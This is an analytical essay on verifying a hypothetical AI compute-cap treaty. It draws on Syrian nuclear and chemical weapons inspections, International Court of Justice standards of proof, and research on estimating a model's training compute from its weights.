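In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Deir al-Zour in eastern Syria. The United States said publicly the next year that it had been a nuclear reactor. Syria let IAEA inspectors visit the ruins once, in June 2008, and they found chemically processed uranium particles. Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt pointed out in *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* (February 2009) that these particles did not match anything in Syria's declared inventory. The agency also had intelligence and procurement records linking three other sites to the building. Syria refused to let inspectors see those sites or return to Deir al-Zour.

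This case gave the agency about as good grounds for a special inspection as North Korea's had. Laboratory results contradicted the declaration, the agency knew which places it wanted to see, and the state had stopped cooperating. Acton and colleagues, including Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, called it the "textbook definition" of a case for a special inspection. Heinonen, who had run the department more recently, made the same argument in November 2010. Neither Mohamed ElBaradei, Director General until late 2009, nor his successor Yukiya Amano requested a special inspection.

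The IAEA held back for reasons other than the quality of its evidence. Acton and colleagues traced its hesitation to North Korea, where its request for a special inspection had set off an international crisis. According to Heinonen, the Board had also decided in the early 1990s that special inspections should happen "in rare occasions only", which some officials came to read as almost never. He thought they had misread the decision, because special inspections would be rare only since most states cooperate, and the agency should still use them whenever a state did not.

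ElBaradei also appealed to principle, telling the Board in November 2008 that "people and countries are innocent until proven guilty". Acton and colleagues answered that a state under safeguards can halt an investigation by refusing entry, which a criminal suspect cannot do. Their objection seems right. The presumption of innocence is a rule about verdicts, and if it also governed requests for access, a state could avoid being found in violation by refusing them.

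Under Amano, the agency kept requesting voluntary access, though he called a special inspection "one of the options," according to The National's *IAEA considers forced inspection of Syrian nuclear site*. In a talk that VOA covered, he said only that it was "possible, or quite possible" that the building had been a reactor. Diplomats and analysts expected the agency to avoid confronting Syria while tension with Iran was rising, according to the Mail & Guardian. Crail reports that in September 2010 Amano warned the Board that information about the site was deteriorating or already lost.

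In June 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in breach on that basis and reported it to the Security Council. The agency had accused Syria of a violation without first using its strongest power to investigate one. An inspection would be expected to come first, since opening one probably takes less evidence, legally, than finding a breach. But in Syria's case, requesting the inspection seems to have been politically harder than finding a breach.

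### How the Syrian case ended

The case made no progress until rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, gave the agency unrestricted access to sites in Syria. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that samples from one of three related locations contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Syria sent the agency a letter on 17 July 2026 declaring a site that the old government had concealed, and inspectors found tons of nuclear material there, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

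The total was larger than the first reports suggested, at about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons in fuel rods (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The agency also established that Syria had made the reactor's fuel at a domestic plant. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) describes the reactor as a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated design similar to North Korea's at Yongbyon. The current Director General, Rafael Grossi, called it "very efficient" at producing material for nuclear weapons (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

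The Board closed the case by consensus on 9 September 2026. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) quotes the agency's final finding that the bombed building was "very likely" a reactor, the same phrase it used in 2011. Member governments were less cautious. In *Statement by the Nordic and Baltic States* (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), those governments treated the result as proof that the earlier findings were accurate, but noted that some sample results were still to come. Britain's representative said in the statement *Syria* (Farrey, 2026) that the world now knew Assad's government had built an undeclared reactor, but asked for more information on where the uranium came from. Excavation at the reactor site continues, according to AP.

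So the suspicion was sound, but the agency waited some 18 years from its first visit for the access that would confirm it. A special inspection might not have confirmed it sooner, because Syria could have refused, as North Korea did. Even if Syria had opened the three suspect sites, the inspectors might have missed the uranium, which turned up at a location the agency learned about only from the new government. A formal request would more likely have produced a refusal on the record. Acton and colleagues wanted the Board to treat such a refusal as grounds for a finding of breach, which could have come two years earlier than it did.

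One correct suspicion doesn't show that suspicions backed by intelligence are usually right. In early 2003, the United States and Britain were confident that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, and they were wrong. Inspectors were in Iraq at the time and were finding none. A good inspection system would have given a quick answer in both countries, which is an argument for letting accusers request inspections without being nearly certain.

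### Why nobody has requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection

The CWC's rules favour the accuser, but no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 16 years, or even asked for clarification through the OPCW, according to Gade (2013) in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*. Some members put formal questions to Russia in 2021, but there is no public record of a challenge inspection since Gade's paper.

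Gade, a former chief inspector at the OPCW, credited "mutual confidence and trust" between the members, together with the organisation's own work. He concedes at the start of his article that some members had violated the Convention, which weakens this explanation a little. Events in Syria have made it much harder to believe. Syria joined in 2013, declared its chemical weapons and gave them up for destruction. Other governments doubted for years that the declaration was complete, and they were right. Hammoud (2026), in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, reported for the Syrian state news agency that in September 2026 Syria was working with international inspectors to destroy chemical weapons the old government had never declared. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that at least 42 aerial bombs had been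 destroyed.

Assad's government hid chemical weapons for about eleven years while belonging to a treaty that let any other member demand an inspection. No member demanded one, and trust in his government was plainly not the reason.

Governments had other ways to investigate. In 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission to examine reports of chemical attacks in Syria, and a separate team questioned Syrian officials about the gaps in their declaration. These efforts let governments press for answers without making a formal accusation of their own, which is probably the best explanation for why none requested a challenge inspection in Syria. But these methods depended largely on Syrian cooperation, and the undeclared weapons stayed hidden until the government fell. The UN Security Council (2026) was still hearing in September about efforts to deal with the gaps in the original declaration.

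A second possibility is that accusers fear retaliation. A government that demands entry to a rival's military base can expect the rival to demand entry to one of its own, and large powers have many bases and chemical plants that they would rather keep private. If fear of retaliation were the whole explanation, small countries with little to hide should have made some requests. They haven't, but they also tend to lack the satellites and spies that would tell them where to look. The record is therefore consistent with the retaliation theory but only weak evidence for it.

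Fear of retaliatory inspections also can't explain why the IAEA held back over Syria, since the agency has no military bases to inspect. Its staff may have feared that Syria would retaliate by threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea had.

Accusers may also be unwilling to reveal their intelligence, because the accused could work out from the details in a request which of its communications or officials had leaked. In the Korean case, the government that supplied the photographs partly avoided this problem by giving them to the IAEA, whose staff showed them to the Board behind closed doors. That government never had to make the accusation itself, whereas a CWC request has to come from a member state under its own name. Fear of exposing intelligence is therefore a more plausible reason for silence under the CWC than under IAEA safeguards. It does little to explain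 the restraint over Deir al-Zour, where the United States had already made its accusation in public.

The remaining explanation, political risk, has the most direct evidence. A challenge inspection is a public accusation of cheating on a treaty against weapons of mass destruction. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks reckless and the accused state can claim to have been cleared, even if it moved the evidence beforehand. Blix avoided the words "special inspection" for months because they were dramatic. The agency's later leaders remembered how North Korea had reacted, and they preferred to keep making requests of Syria rather than demand a special inspection. This evidence comes from nuclear inspections, but there is little reason to think that governments find it easier to accuse each other over chemical weapons.

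Governments may have held back some requests for challenge inspections simply because they did not know which building to name, even when they were quite sure that a declaration was incomplete. Syria's hidden nuclear material was at a site the IAEA had not known about, and its undeclared chemical weapons may have been just as hard to locate. If this explains even a few of the missing requests, an accuser whose best evidence is an open-weight model could face the same problem, because the weights may not show where the model was trained.

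These explanations would not apply equally to AI. An accuser that relied on Model M's weights would have less intelligence to protect, although it would still have to explain how it picked the data centre. Fear of retaliation would probably be greater, because leading data centres hold secrets. The United States and China would each know that making the first inspection request would invite one in return.

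### Whether an unused power still deters

Gade in effect reads the CWC record as evidence that the system works. On this view, governments don't keep illegal weapons because they know an inspection could be requested at any time and would be hard to block, so nobody needs to request one. The opposite reading is that governments have noticed that nobody ever requests inspections, and the right to demand one gives a cheat no reason to stop if he expects it to go unused.

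Both readings are consistent with an empty record, so the lack of requests over 16 years, or nearly 30, is not evidence for either. Violations discovered by other means are more informative. Syria built a reactor while the IAEA had the power to demand special inspections, and kept chemical weapons while every other CWC member could request a challenge inspection. Nobody used these powers, and their existence did not prevent the violations. This supports the pessimistic reading, at least for a government as determined as Assad's, which was fighting a civil war for most of the period and faced greater threats than inspections.

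The pessimist's evidence is biased toward failures of deterrence, however, because these eventually make the news. A government that considered hiding a stockpile but decided against it because an inspection might expose it would leave nothing for outsiders to find. The CWC may have deterred several governments and failed with one, but nobody can count those it deterred.

Cooperation can also make a power look more neglected than it is. Heinonen notes that the IAEA could have invoked special inspections in South Korea and Libya but didn't need to, because both gave it the access it wanted. States that sign an additional protocol, a voluntary supplement to their safeguards agreement, also let inspectors visit some undeclared places through a less confrontational procedure. None of the eight states that UNIDIR lists as having breached their safeguards agreements had an additional protocol in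 force at the time. A formal power may encourage such cooperation even when it isn't used, because refusing an informal request is riskier when a binding one could follow.

For that to work, the state has to believe that the binding request would follow, and each time it doesn't, the next one becomes less believable. Acton and colleagues warned in 2009 that if the agency did not ask for a special inspection in Syria, future suspects would cite the precedent. The lack of precedent was also part of why Blix hesitated, since nobody had ever used a special inspection against an undeclared site and the step looked extreme. His one attempt ended in a crisis, which made the next Director General more reluctant, and by 2010 the power had gone unused for 17 years.

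An AI agreement would start with no history of inspections, so the first request would be dramatic. If the case were Model M, a government would be making that first accusation on the basis of a disputed estimate, against a state that could deny everything. It would be strongly tempted to send another polite question instead. Some drafters would avoid this problem with automatic triggers. The yearly inspection quotas in the 1987 missile treaty are a more familiar way to reduce it, because a request is not much of an accusation when each side expects the other to use its inspections every year.

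## How international courts weigh technical evidence

A yearly quota of inspections would let the accuser inspect without first persuading anyone. Under most other arrangements, somebody would have to decide whether the estimate for Model M was good enough, and a finding of breach would require that decision even under a quota. The arms control treaties give little guidance on how to make it. International judges have assessed technical evidence such as naval experiments, satellite images and water samples since 1949, so the drafters of an AI agreement would probably start with how those judges weighed it.

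Most of the record on technical evidence comes from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. The court is unlikely to hear a dispute over Model M, because it needs both sides' consent and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction.

### Four standards of proof

No treaty arranges the standards on a single scale, but lawyers commonly use four, listed here from weakest to strongest:

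- A prima facie case would succeed if the other side gave no answer.
- Reasonable grounds exist when enough reliable information supports a belief, even if other explanations remain possible.
- On the balance of probabilities, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than false.
- Fully conclusive evidence leaves the judges with no serious doubt.

A prima facie case mainly determines which party must respond next. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) held in 1998 that a complainant with a prima facie case wins unless the defendant effectively refutes it. Blix relied on much the same idea when he claimed access to North Korea's military sites.

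Evidence can provide reasonable grounds for a suspicion without proving it on the balance of probabilities. For example, an investigator may have reasonable grounds to suspect each of two people of committing the same act alone, but it cannot be more likely than not that each of them did so.

### Mines in Albanian waters

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, and 44 men died. Three weeks later British minesweepers found a recently laid minefield there. Britain argued that Yugoslav ships had laid it with Albania's connivance, or at least that Albania had known about it. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the ICJ rejected the claim of connivance but accepted that Albania had known about the minefield.

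The main evidence for connivance came from a former Yugoslav naval officer, who said he had seen mines loaded onto two ships shortly before the explosions. The Court sent experts to the Yugoslav port to check his account. It still found that his evidence did not prove where the mines had gone, and that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" required more certainty.

Britain had only circumstantial evidence that Albania had known about the mines. The Court held that a state's control of its territory does not prove that it knows of everything unlawful that happens there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But that control does keep the victim from collecting direct proof, so the Court said the victim should have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The Court still required that these inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

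The court drew some of its inferences from Albania's conduct. Albania watched the strait closely and had fired towards British ships. After the British sweep, it protested about the minesweepers but did not protest about the mines or open an inquiry.

The Court drew its other inferences from an experiment. It had appointed three naval officers, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. It found their first report not entirely conclusive and asked them to test their answers on site. Two of them went to the Albanian coast. On a moonless night, a small ship with its lights out sailed past a monastery where Albania kept a lookout post. Observers there heard its motor from 1,800 metres away and could see it out to about 1,900. The minelayers would have spent at least two hours in the area and passed within about 500 metres of the shore. The Court held Albania responsible for the explosions by eleven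 votes to five.

Judge Zoričić disagreed, pointing out that the experts had assumed normal weather and a normal watch, while the Court knew neither the date of the minelaying nor the weather that night. A contemporary editorial comment, *Corfu Channel Case*, argued that the more liberal rule in practice shifted the burden of proof. That seems to describe the effect accurately, since Albania's silence did its case a good deal of harm.

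The judgment would help an accuser in the dispute over Model M. It confirms that a government may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and can't just reply that it knows nothing. State A also controls the data centres and the training records, so the accuser could ask for the same latitude in using circumstantial evidence. The accuser might argue that 116,000 H100s would draw about 160 megawatts, which a government could hardly overlook. Zoričić's objection would apply too, because an electricity company can know that a building uses a lot of power without knowing whether its machines are training one model or serving thousands of customers.

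The Corfu Channel judgment is less favorable to an accuser that wants to collect the evidence itself. Britain had swept the channel for mines over Albania's objections, partly to secure them as evidence before anyone could remove them. The ICJ held unanimously that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, though it relied on what the sweep had found. It said that, in practice, only the most powerful states would have a right to intervene for evidence. An accuser worried that State A will delete its records therefore needs the agreement to grant a right of entry.

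In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to show the International Court of Justice certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion against it. If drafters of an AI agreement want a state's refusal to produce training logs to count against it, they should say so in the text.

### Matching serial numbers that proved too little

In the Oil Platforms case, the ICJ found circumstantial evidence insufficient. In October 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. In April 1988, the warship USS Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine. After each incident, the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms and claimed self-defence. The ICJ (2003) ruled that the United States had to prove Iran's responsibility. If the evidence against Iran was insufficient, the American argument failed, and the judges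 did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to be responsible.

The evidence on the missile was poor. The American satellite images were not clear enough to establish that Iran had missile equipment in the area, even after experts on both sides had interpreted them. A Kuwaiti officer had seen a missile pass overhead, but he gave his statement ten years later, and the Arabic version omitted the direction of flight. Nobody had recovered fragments of the missile, and the United States offered an analysis of fragments from earlier attacks, which the Court called "suggestive, but no more".

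The experts also disagreed about the missile's range and whether it always flew straight. The Court declined to choose between them, because several versions of the missile existed and nobody had shown which one hit the tanker. It gave little weight to the shipping publications that blamed Iran, because it didn't know where they had got their information, and many reports based on one source are no stronger evidence than that source alone.

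The evidence on the mine was much better. Searchers found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching those on mines aboard an Iranian vessel. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", noting that both Iran and Iraq had been laying mines at the time. In the Corfu Channel case, by contrast, the judges thought they had ruled out every way the mines could have been laid without Albania's knowledge.

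An analysis of Model M has an advantage over the missile evidence because the analysts have the disputed model itself. But if they calibrate their method on other developers' models, State A can object that their conclusions rest on those models, much as the missile evidence rested on other missiles. Five institutes that run the same code on the same weights would count as roughly one source, so they would do better to use different methods.

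The Court's strictness in this case is a poor guide to the evidence needed for an inspection, because the United States was trying to justify a naval bombardment it had already carried out, a far graver step than sending inspectors.

### Graver charges need stronger proof

In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia and Herzegovina's genocide case against Serbia, the Court tied the standard of proof to the gravity of the charge. Citing the Corfu judgment, it held that charges of exceptional gravity require "fully conclusive" evidence both that the crime took place and that the accused state was responsible. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

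The ICJ demanded stronger proof because the accusation was serious, and did not take its standards of proof from criminal law. Its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that a state's responsibility under the Genocide Convention is not criminal. The same demand for stronger proof could therefore apply to other kinds of treaty breach.

The Court found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but not that it had committed genocide, according to the ICJ's press release, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007). Bosnia had less to prove on the duty to prevent, because a state can fail in that duty without ordering or controlling the killers, so the different standards of proof don't fully explain the split.

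An accuser could divide its case over Model M in the same way, separating the claim that a company in State A exceeded the cap and nobody declared the run from the much graver claim that the government knew and hid it. The second claim needs evidence about officials, which a model's weights do not contain.

### When each side brings its own scientists

Argentina sued Uruguay over pulp mills on the river between them, claiming that the one in operation was polluting the water. Both governments produced scientific studies, and some of their scientists addressed the ICJ as members of the legal teams rather than as expert witnesses, so the other side's lawyers couldn't cross-examine them. According to International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in Pulp Mills dispute*, the Court expressed concern about this.

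The judges then assessed the rival studies themselves. They were not satisfied, for example, that the mill had caused an algal bloom in 2009, since the river carried nutrients from many other sources. As McDermott recounts, the 2010 judgment held that Uruguay had broken the treaty governing the river but gave Argentina no remedy. Uruguay had failed to inform and consult properly before authorising the mills. A dispute over Model M could plausibly end the same way, with the complaint succeeding on procedure but failing on the science, because a missing declaration may be easier to prove than the exact size of a run.

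*Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) called the Court's treatment of the science methodologically flawed. The two judges thought the Court should have appointed its own experts or had the parties' experts cross-examined. Because it did neither, they felt unable to say whether Uruguay had polluted the river. They also criticised the use of "experts fantômes", specialists whom the Court consults privately, so that the parties cannot answer them. *Declaration of Judge Yusuf* argued that if the Court had ordered an expert report, both governments would have had more confidence in its technical conclusions.

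The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has changed some of its practices on scientific evidence. In a case about Japanese whaling, decided in 2014, lawyers cross-examined the scientists. The ICJ (2018) later restated its view that people who give scientific evidence should testify as witnesses or experts, so that the other side and the judges can question them.

The International Court of Justice appointed four experts to help it assess how much compensation Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for an unlawful war. Congo claimed compensation for 180,000 civilian deaths. In 2022 the Court put the number at between 10,000 and 15,000 and awarded a global sum of $325 million for all the damage. It could accept a wide range because it had already found Uganda responsible in 2005, and only the amount remained to be decided. With Model M, a range that extends below 10^26 FLOP would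 leave it uncertain whether there was a breach.

WTO panels consult outside scientists more routinely. Under the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health measures, a panel should seek advice when a dispute raises technical issues, from experts it chooses in consultation with the parties. The experts answer written questions, and both sides can comment on the answers and question the experts at a meeting.

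Two appeals set limits on this practice. In 1999, in a dispute over Japanese restrictions on imported fruit, the Appellate Body held that a panel may not use its experts to build a case that the complainant has failed to make. In 2008, in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, it faulted a panel for consulting two scientists who had taken part in the evaluations at issue. If the treaty body for an AI agreement followed these rulings, its experts could test an accuser's estimate but perhaps not replace a bad one with their own, unless the agreement gave them that job. Many of the people best able to estimate training compute have also worked for a leading developer, so State A would likely object to their appointment.

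### Reasonable grounds in the Syrian investigations

The OPCW's members set up the Investigation and Identification Team in 2018 to establish who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team needs reasonable grounds for its conclusions, a standard the OPCW (2023) equates with "a sufficient and reliable body of information". It is not a court and has no authority to make final findings of non-compliance, which it leaves to the member governments.

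In its newest finding, the OPCW (2026) reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine in the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people whom it could name and affecting dozens more. Its investigation team reviewed over 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples. It also examined the remains of the cylinder and tested whether somebody had staged the scene. Syria's new government gave the team full access to the country, which it had not had in any earlier investigation.

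The OPCW had met the same standard in its report on Douma, where chlorine killed 43 people in April 2018. It complained that Syria had refused to let its investigators visit the sites, but they had physical samples from an earlier OPCW mission there. The Douma report shows that investigators can meet a fairly demanding standard from outside a country, but not that they can do so with a single kind of evidence.

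The reasonable grounds standard also limits what investigators can conclude. In its first report, the OPCW (2020) blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks but could not establish the specific chain of command to the required degree of certainty. The organisation also rejected a Syrian government claim, finding "no reasonable grounds" to conclude that Islamic State had used chemical weapons in a 2017 attack that the government had reported, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW*.

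The findings were controversial despite their careful wording. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the first report as the first formal accusation by the organisation's staff that a member had used chemical weapons. In a document circulated by the United Nations (2020), opponents called the report's conclusions "entirely predictable" and said that Western countries had imposed the team in breach of the Convention. Laboratory work could not have answered this objection to the investigators' mandate. Before any party is suspected of a violation, an AI agreement would benefit from specifying who may investigate.

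### Why judges rarely give a percentage

ICJ judges almost never say how probable a claim must be for them to accept it, probably in part because they come from different legal traditions. Lawyers from common law countries are used to named standards such as the balance of probabilities, while civil law judges tend to ask whether the evidence has convinced them. Leaving the standard unstated allows the court's fifteen judges to agree that evidence is insufficient without agreeing on how much would have been enough.

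There are also no statistics on how often coastal states know about secret minefields, so a figure of 80 percent would look more exact than the reasoning behind it. The losing government could quote the figure to tell its public that the Court admitted a one in five chance of being wrong.

Critics complain that governments have to guess how much proof the International Court of Justice requires. In the Oil Platforms case, Judge Buergenthal asked whether "sufficient" evidence had to be convincing, preponderant, overwhelming or beyond reasonable doubt. Judge Higgins observed that the Court had told the parties little about what would satisfy it, apart from the general idea that graver charges need stronger evidence.

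The usual defence is that a fixed standard would be too rigid for disputes that range from river pollution to genocide. Bills's thesis at Lund University, which combines case studies with a quantitative review of the Court's practice, finds that the Court's standard adapts to context but has limits. The defence is fair for judges who must hear whatever cases arrive, but less persuasive for an AI agreement, whose drafters know roughly what kind of dispute to expect.

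Compute evidence also differs from a witness's memory because it starts out as a number. Analysts can test a method on models whose training compute they know and report how often it is wrong. A treaty body could require them to state that error rate and still express its own standard in words. Whether it should also adopt a numerical threshold depends partly on how the estimate combines with other evidence.

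### Which standard for which step

No court has ruled on compute evidence, so these standards apply to the steps in the Model M dispute only by analogy. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, offers a good precedent for raising the standard in stages. Its prosecutor needs a "reasonable basis" to open an investigation, and its judges need reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant, substantial grounds to confirm the charges, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

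A prima facie case should be enough to justify putting a question to State A. The accuser would publish an estimate above the cap, explain the method and show that no declared run fits. The Corfu judgment gives only limited support for requiring less. It suggests that a state may have to explain an unlawful act merely because it happened on its territory, but nobody in that case doubted that there were mines in the channel, and it is uncertain whether anything unlawful happened with Model M.

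"Reasonable grounds" seems about the right standard of proof for an inspection. The accuser should have to show reasonable grounds to believe both that an undeclared run took place and that the named site is likely to hold evidence of it. The compute estimate is relevant only to whether the run took place.

Borrowing the phrase from the OPCW team carries some risk, because the team worked on the Kafr Zeita case for almost two years before using it. A treaty body that expected a similar file before sending inspectors would hardly ever send them. The agreement should therefore apply the standard to the information available when the request arrives, and set a deadline for the decision. Some would prefer no standard at all, as in the CWC, because State A could use any legal test to delay the inspection. The deadline would largely solve that problem.

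The balance of probabilities looks adequate for a finding that the training of Model M exceeded the cap. Judge Greenwood similarly argued in the pulp mills dispute that a higher standard would make environmental claims almost impossible to prove. A finding that State A's government knowingly concealed the run should require something close to fully conclusive evidence. The treaty body could then make the lesser finding without the graver one, as the ICJ did with Albania.

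By the same reasoning, severe sanctions should need the strongest proof, but governments have not been so strict. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights after two of the team's reports, both of which used the "reasonable grounds" standard, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions without meeting any standard of proof. Syria's suspension was reversible. If other governments cut off State A's supply of chips because of a mistaken estimate, they could lift the ban later, but State A's developers would not get back the lost time.

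## Experiments on estimating training compute from model weights

Governments might cut off a country's chips because of an estimate of training compute, but nobody yet knows how often such estimates are wrong. No published study appears to have taken a leading model with an unknown history and estimated its total training compute from the weights. Researchers have solved parts of the problem, mostly on models far smaller than Model M. Their best results are on a related question, whether one model descends from another.

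### Why the number of tokens is the hard part

The usual rule of thumb for training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains the factor of six. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about six.

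The formula omits the computation that relates each token to earlier ones in the same passage, which grows with the passage's length. This omission hardly matters when passages are much shorter, in tokens, than twelve times the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent one token). For a model with a width of 16,000, twelve times the width is about 190,000 tokens, and developers normally do most of their training on shorter passages.

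When a model's parameter count is known, nearly all the uncertainty about its training compute comes from the number of training tokens. If analysts' estimate of the token count is off by a factor of three, their compute estimate will be off by the same factor.

Knowing N barely narrows down D. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists training figures for a dozen open models, and those with three billion parameters were trained on anywhere from one trillion to 15 trillion tokens. People who need a figure for D therefore take it from the developer. *Limite 1B* (2026) compares several models using 6ND with token counts from public reports, and for one family it has to assume the count reported for the previous generation. It calls the result "an estimate, not a measured total". In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate the carbon emissions of 5,227 popular open models. They used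 whatever the developers had disclosed and filled the gaps using patterns from better-documented models. Estimating compute directly from the weights would have been simpler, but no one knows how to do it.

### Working backwards from the model's loss

One way to infer D is to measure how well the model predicts text. The usual measure is the loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models get bigger and train on more data, and a formula describing this is called a scaling law. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

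L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The next two terms are the loss added by having limited parameters and limited data. The paper's published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. An analyst who trusts them can measure L, count N and solve for D.

As an illustration, suppose Model M has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 133 trillion tokens. The penalty for limited size is 0.043 and the penalty for limited data is 0.046, so the predicted loss is 1.778. If the developer had stopped at the cap, after about 33 trillion tokens, the predicted loss would have been 1.800. An accusation that the developer exceeded the cap would therefore rest entirely on a difference of about 0.02, or a little over one percent.

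Suppose the analysts' measurement is off by 0.01. If it is too low, they will infer about 2.4 times the actual number of tokens, and if it is too high, about half. Their compute estimate could then range from 2 × 10^26 to nearly 10^27 FLOP. This error seems tolerable, since even the lower figure is above the cap.

It also assumes the constants are right. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the same formula. They got E = 1.8172 and b = 0.3658, among other changes, and showed that the published constants fit the data badly, partly because of rounding. With their constants, the data penalty for Model M shrinks to 0.014. The same 0.01 error now raises the inferred D about 28-fold or cuts it about 4-fold, and a 4-fold cut puts Model M back at the cap. Stopping at the cap would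 have changed the loss by only 0.009.

Model M is possible under only one of the two sets of constants. Its loss of 1.778 is below the floor in the new fit, so no number of tokens would produce it. The standard error on that floor is 0.03, about twice the entire data penalty. The original paper greatly overstated the certainty of its fit. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) checked one exponent, which governs how to divide compute between model size and data, and got a confidence interval over forty times wider than the published one.

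More data points would help, but Model M is also far outside the range of the experiments. The 2022 paper's models had up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, while Model M has some 30 times the parameters and 270 times the tokens. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied extrapolation from such curves. They took four sets of training runs from the literature, including one for Meta's Llama 3, and searched for curves that fitted each set at least as well as the standard method's curve. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. The extreme curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

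Some of that spread arises because the standard method often stops short of the best fit. Better fitting doesn't always remove the problem. On an artificial data set, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within one percent of the best possible fit but still differed 75-fold. Shorter extrapolations are not entirely reliable either. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) tested several methods on a 20-fold extrapolation, with language models of up to a billion parameters and with models that match images to text, and found that no combination of methods was best for both.

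A more basic difficulty is that loss depends on the text used for the measurement and on how the model divides text into tokens, so constants from one developer's experiments don't transfer cleanly to another's model. Correcting for this properly would require training a series of small models with Model M's own recipe and fitting a new curve, but outsiders don't have the recipe.

### Testing which texts the model has seen

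Analysts could also estimate D using membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. These tests typically rely on models predicting texts they were trained on slightly better than other texts. In principle, analysts could draw random pages from a huge web archive, estimate what share of them Model M was trained on, and multiply that share by the size of the archive.

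If a membership inference test wrongly flagged five percent of the pages in an archive of 200 trillion tokens, the estimate would include 10 trillion tokens that the model was never trained on. Models also retain later training data better than earlier data, so the start of a long run would be the hardest part to detect. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) argue in *WARP* that membership inference tests single samples and so cannot describe a whole training corpus.

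Their own method recovers the mixture of data used in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. They blend the weights of the original and fine-tuned models in different proportions to imitate the stages in between, and look for traces of each type of data. In tests on two small, old language models, the average error in each type's share was as low as 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2. With an error of 0.1, a true share of 30 percent would be estimated as 20 or 40 percent. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) also predicts data mixtures from weights, in small models built for the purpose, and cuts the error of earlier methods by a quarter.

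But a mixture gives only the proportions of each kind of data, and the accuser needs the total amount. A developer could train on 33 trillion tokens or 133 trillion with the same mixture. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) goes further and looks for data that would have much the same effect as the real fine-tuning set, but it assumes that the starting weights and the number of training steps are known. The number of steps is close to what an analyst of Model M needs to find out.

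Data tests may be more useful for establishing when a model was trained. If Model M reliably gave accurate answers about events from after the agreement took effect, some of its training must have happened after that date. That training might still have been only a brief update to an older model.

### Reading statistics of the weight matrices

A model's weights are stored in large tables called matrices, and training changes their overall statistics. If some statistic changed steadily with every training token, it would indicate how long the model had been trained. Researchers have known for some years that weights carry information about training. *Hyper-Representations* (2021) predicted training settings and accuracy from the weights of small networks.

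Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to reading D directly, in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, more than 2,000 times on datasets of different sizes. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to each matrix. To estimate a new model's dataset size, they compared its add-ons with those of reference models trained on datasets of known size, and counted each layer's nearest match as one vote for that match's size.

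With sets of one to six images, the method identified the right size 69 percent of the time and was off by 0.36 images on average. With sets of 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 images, it was right 92 percent of the time, though those five sizes were the only options. Accuracy on a middle range of sizes fell from 86 percent to 77 percent in a repeat of the test on a newer version of Stable Diffusion.

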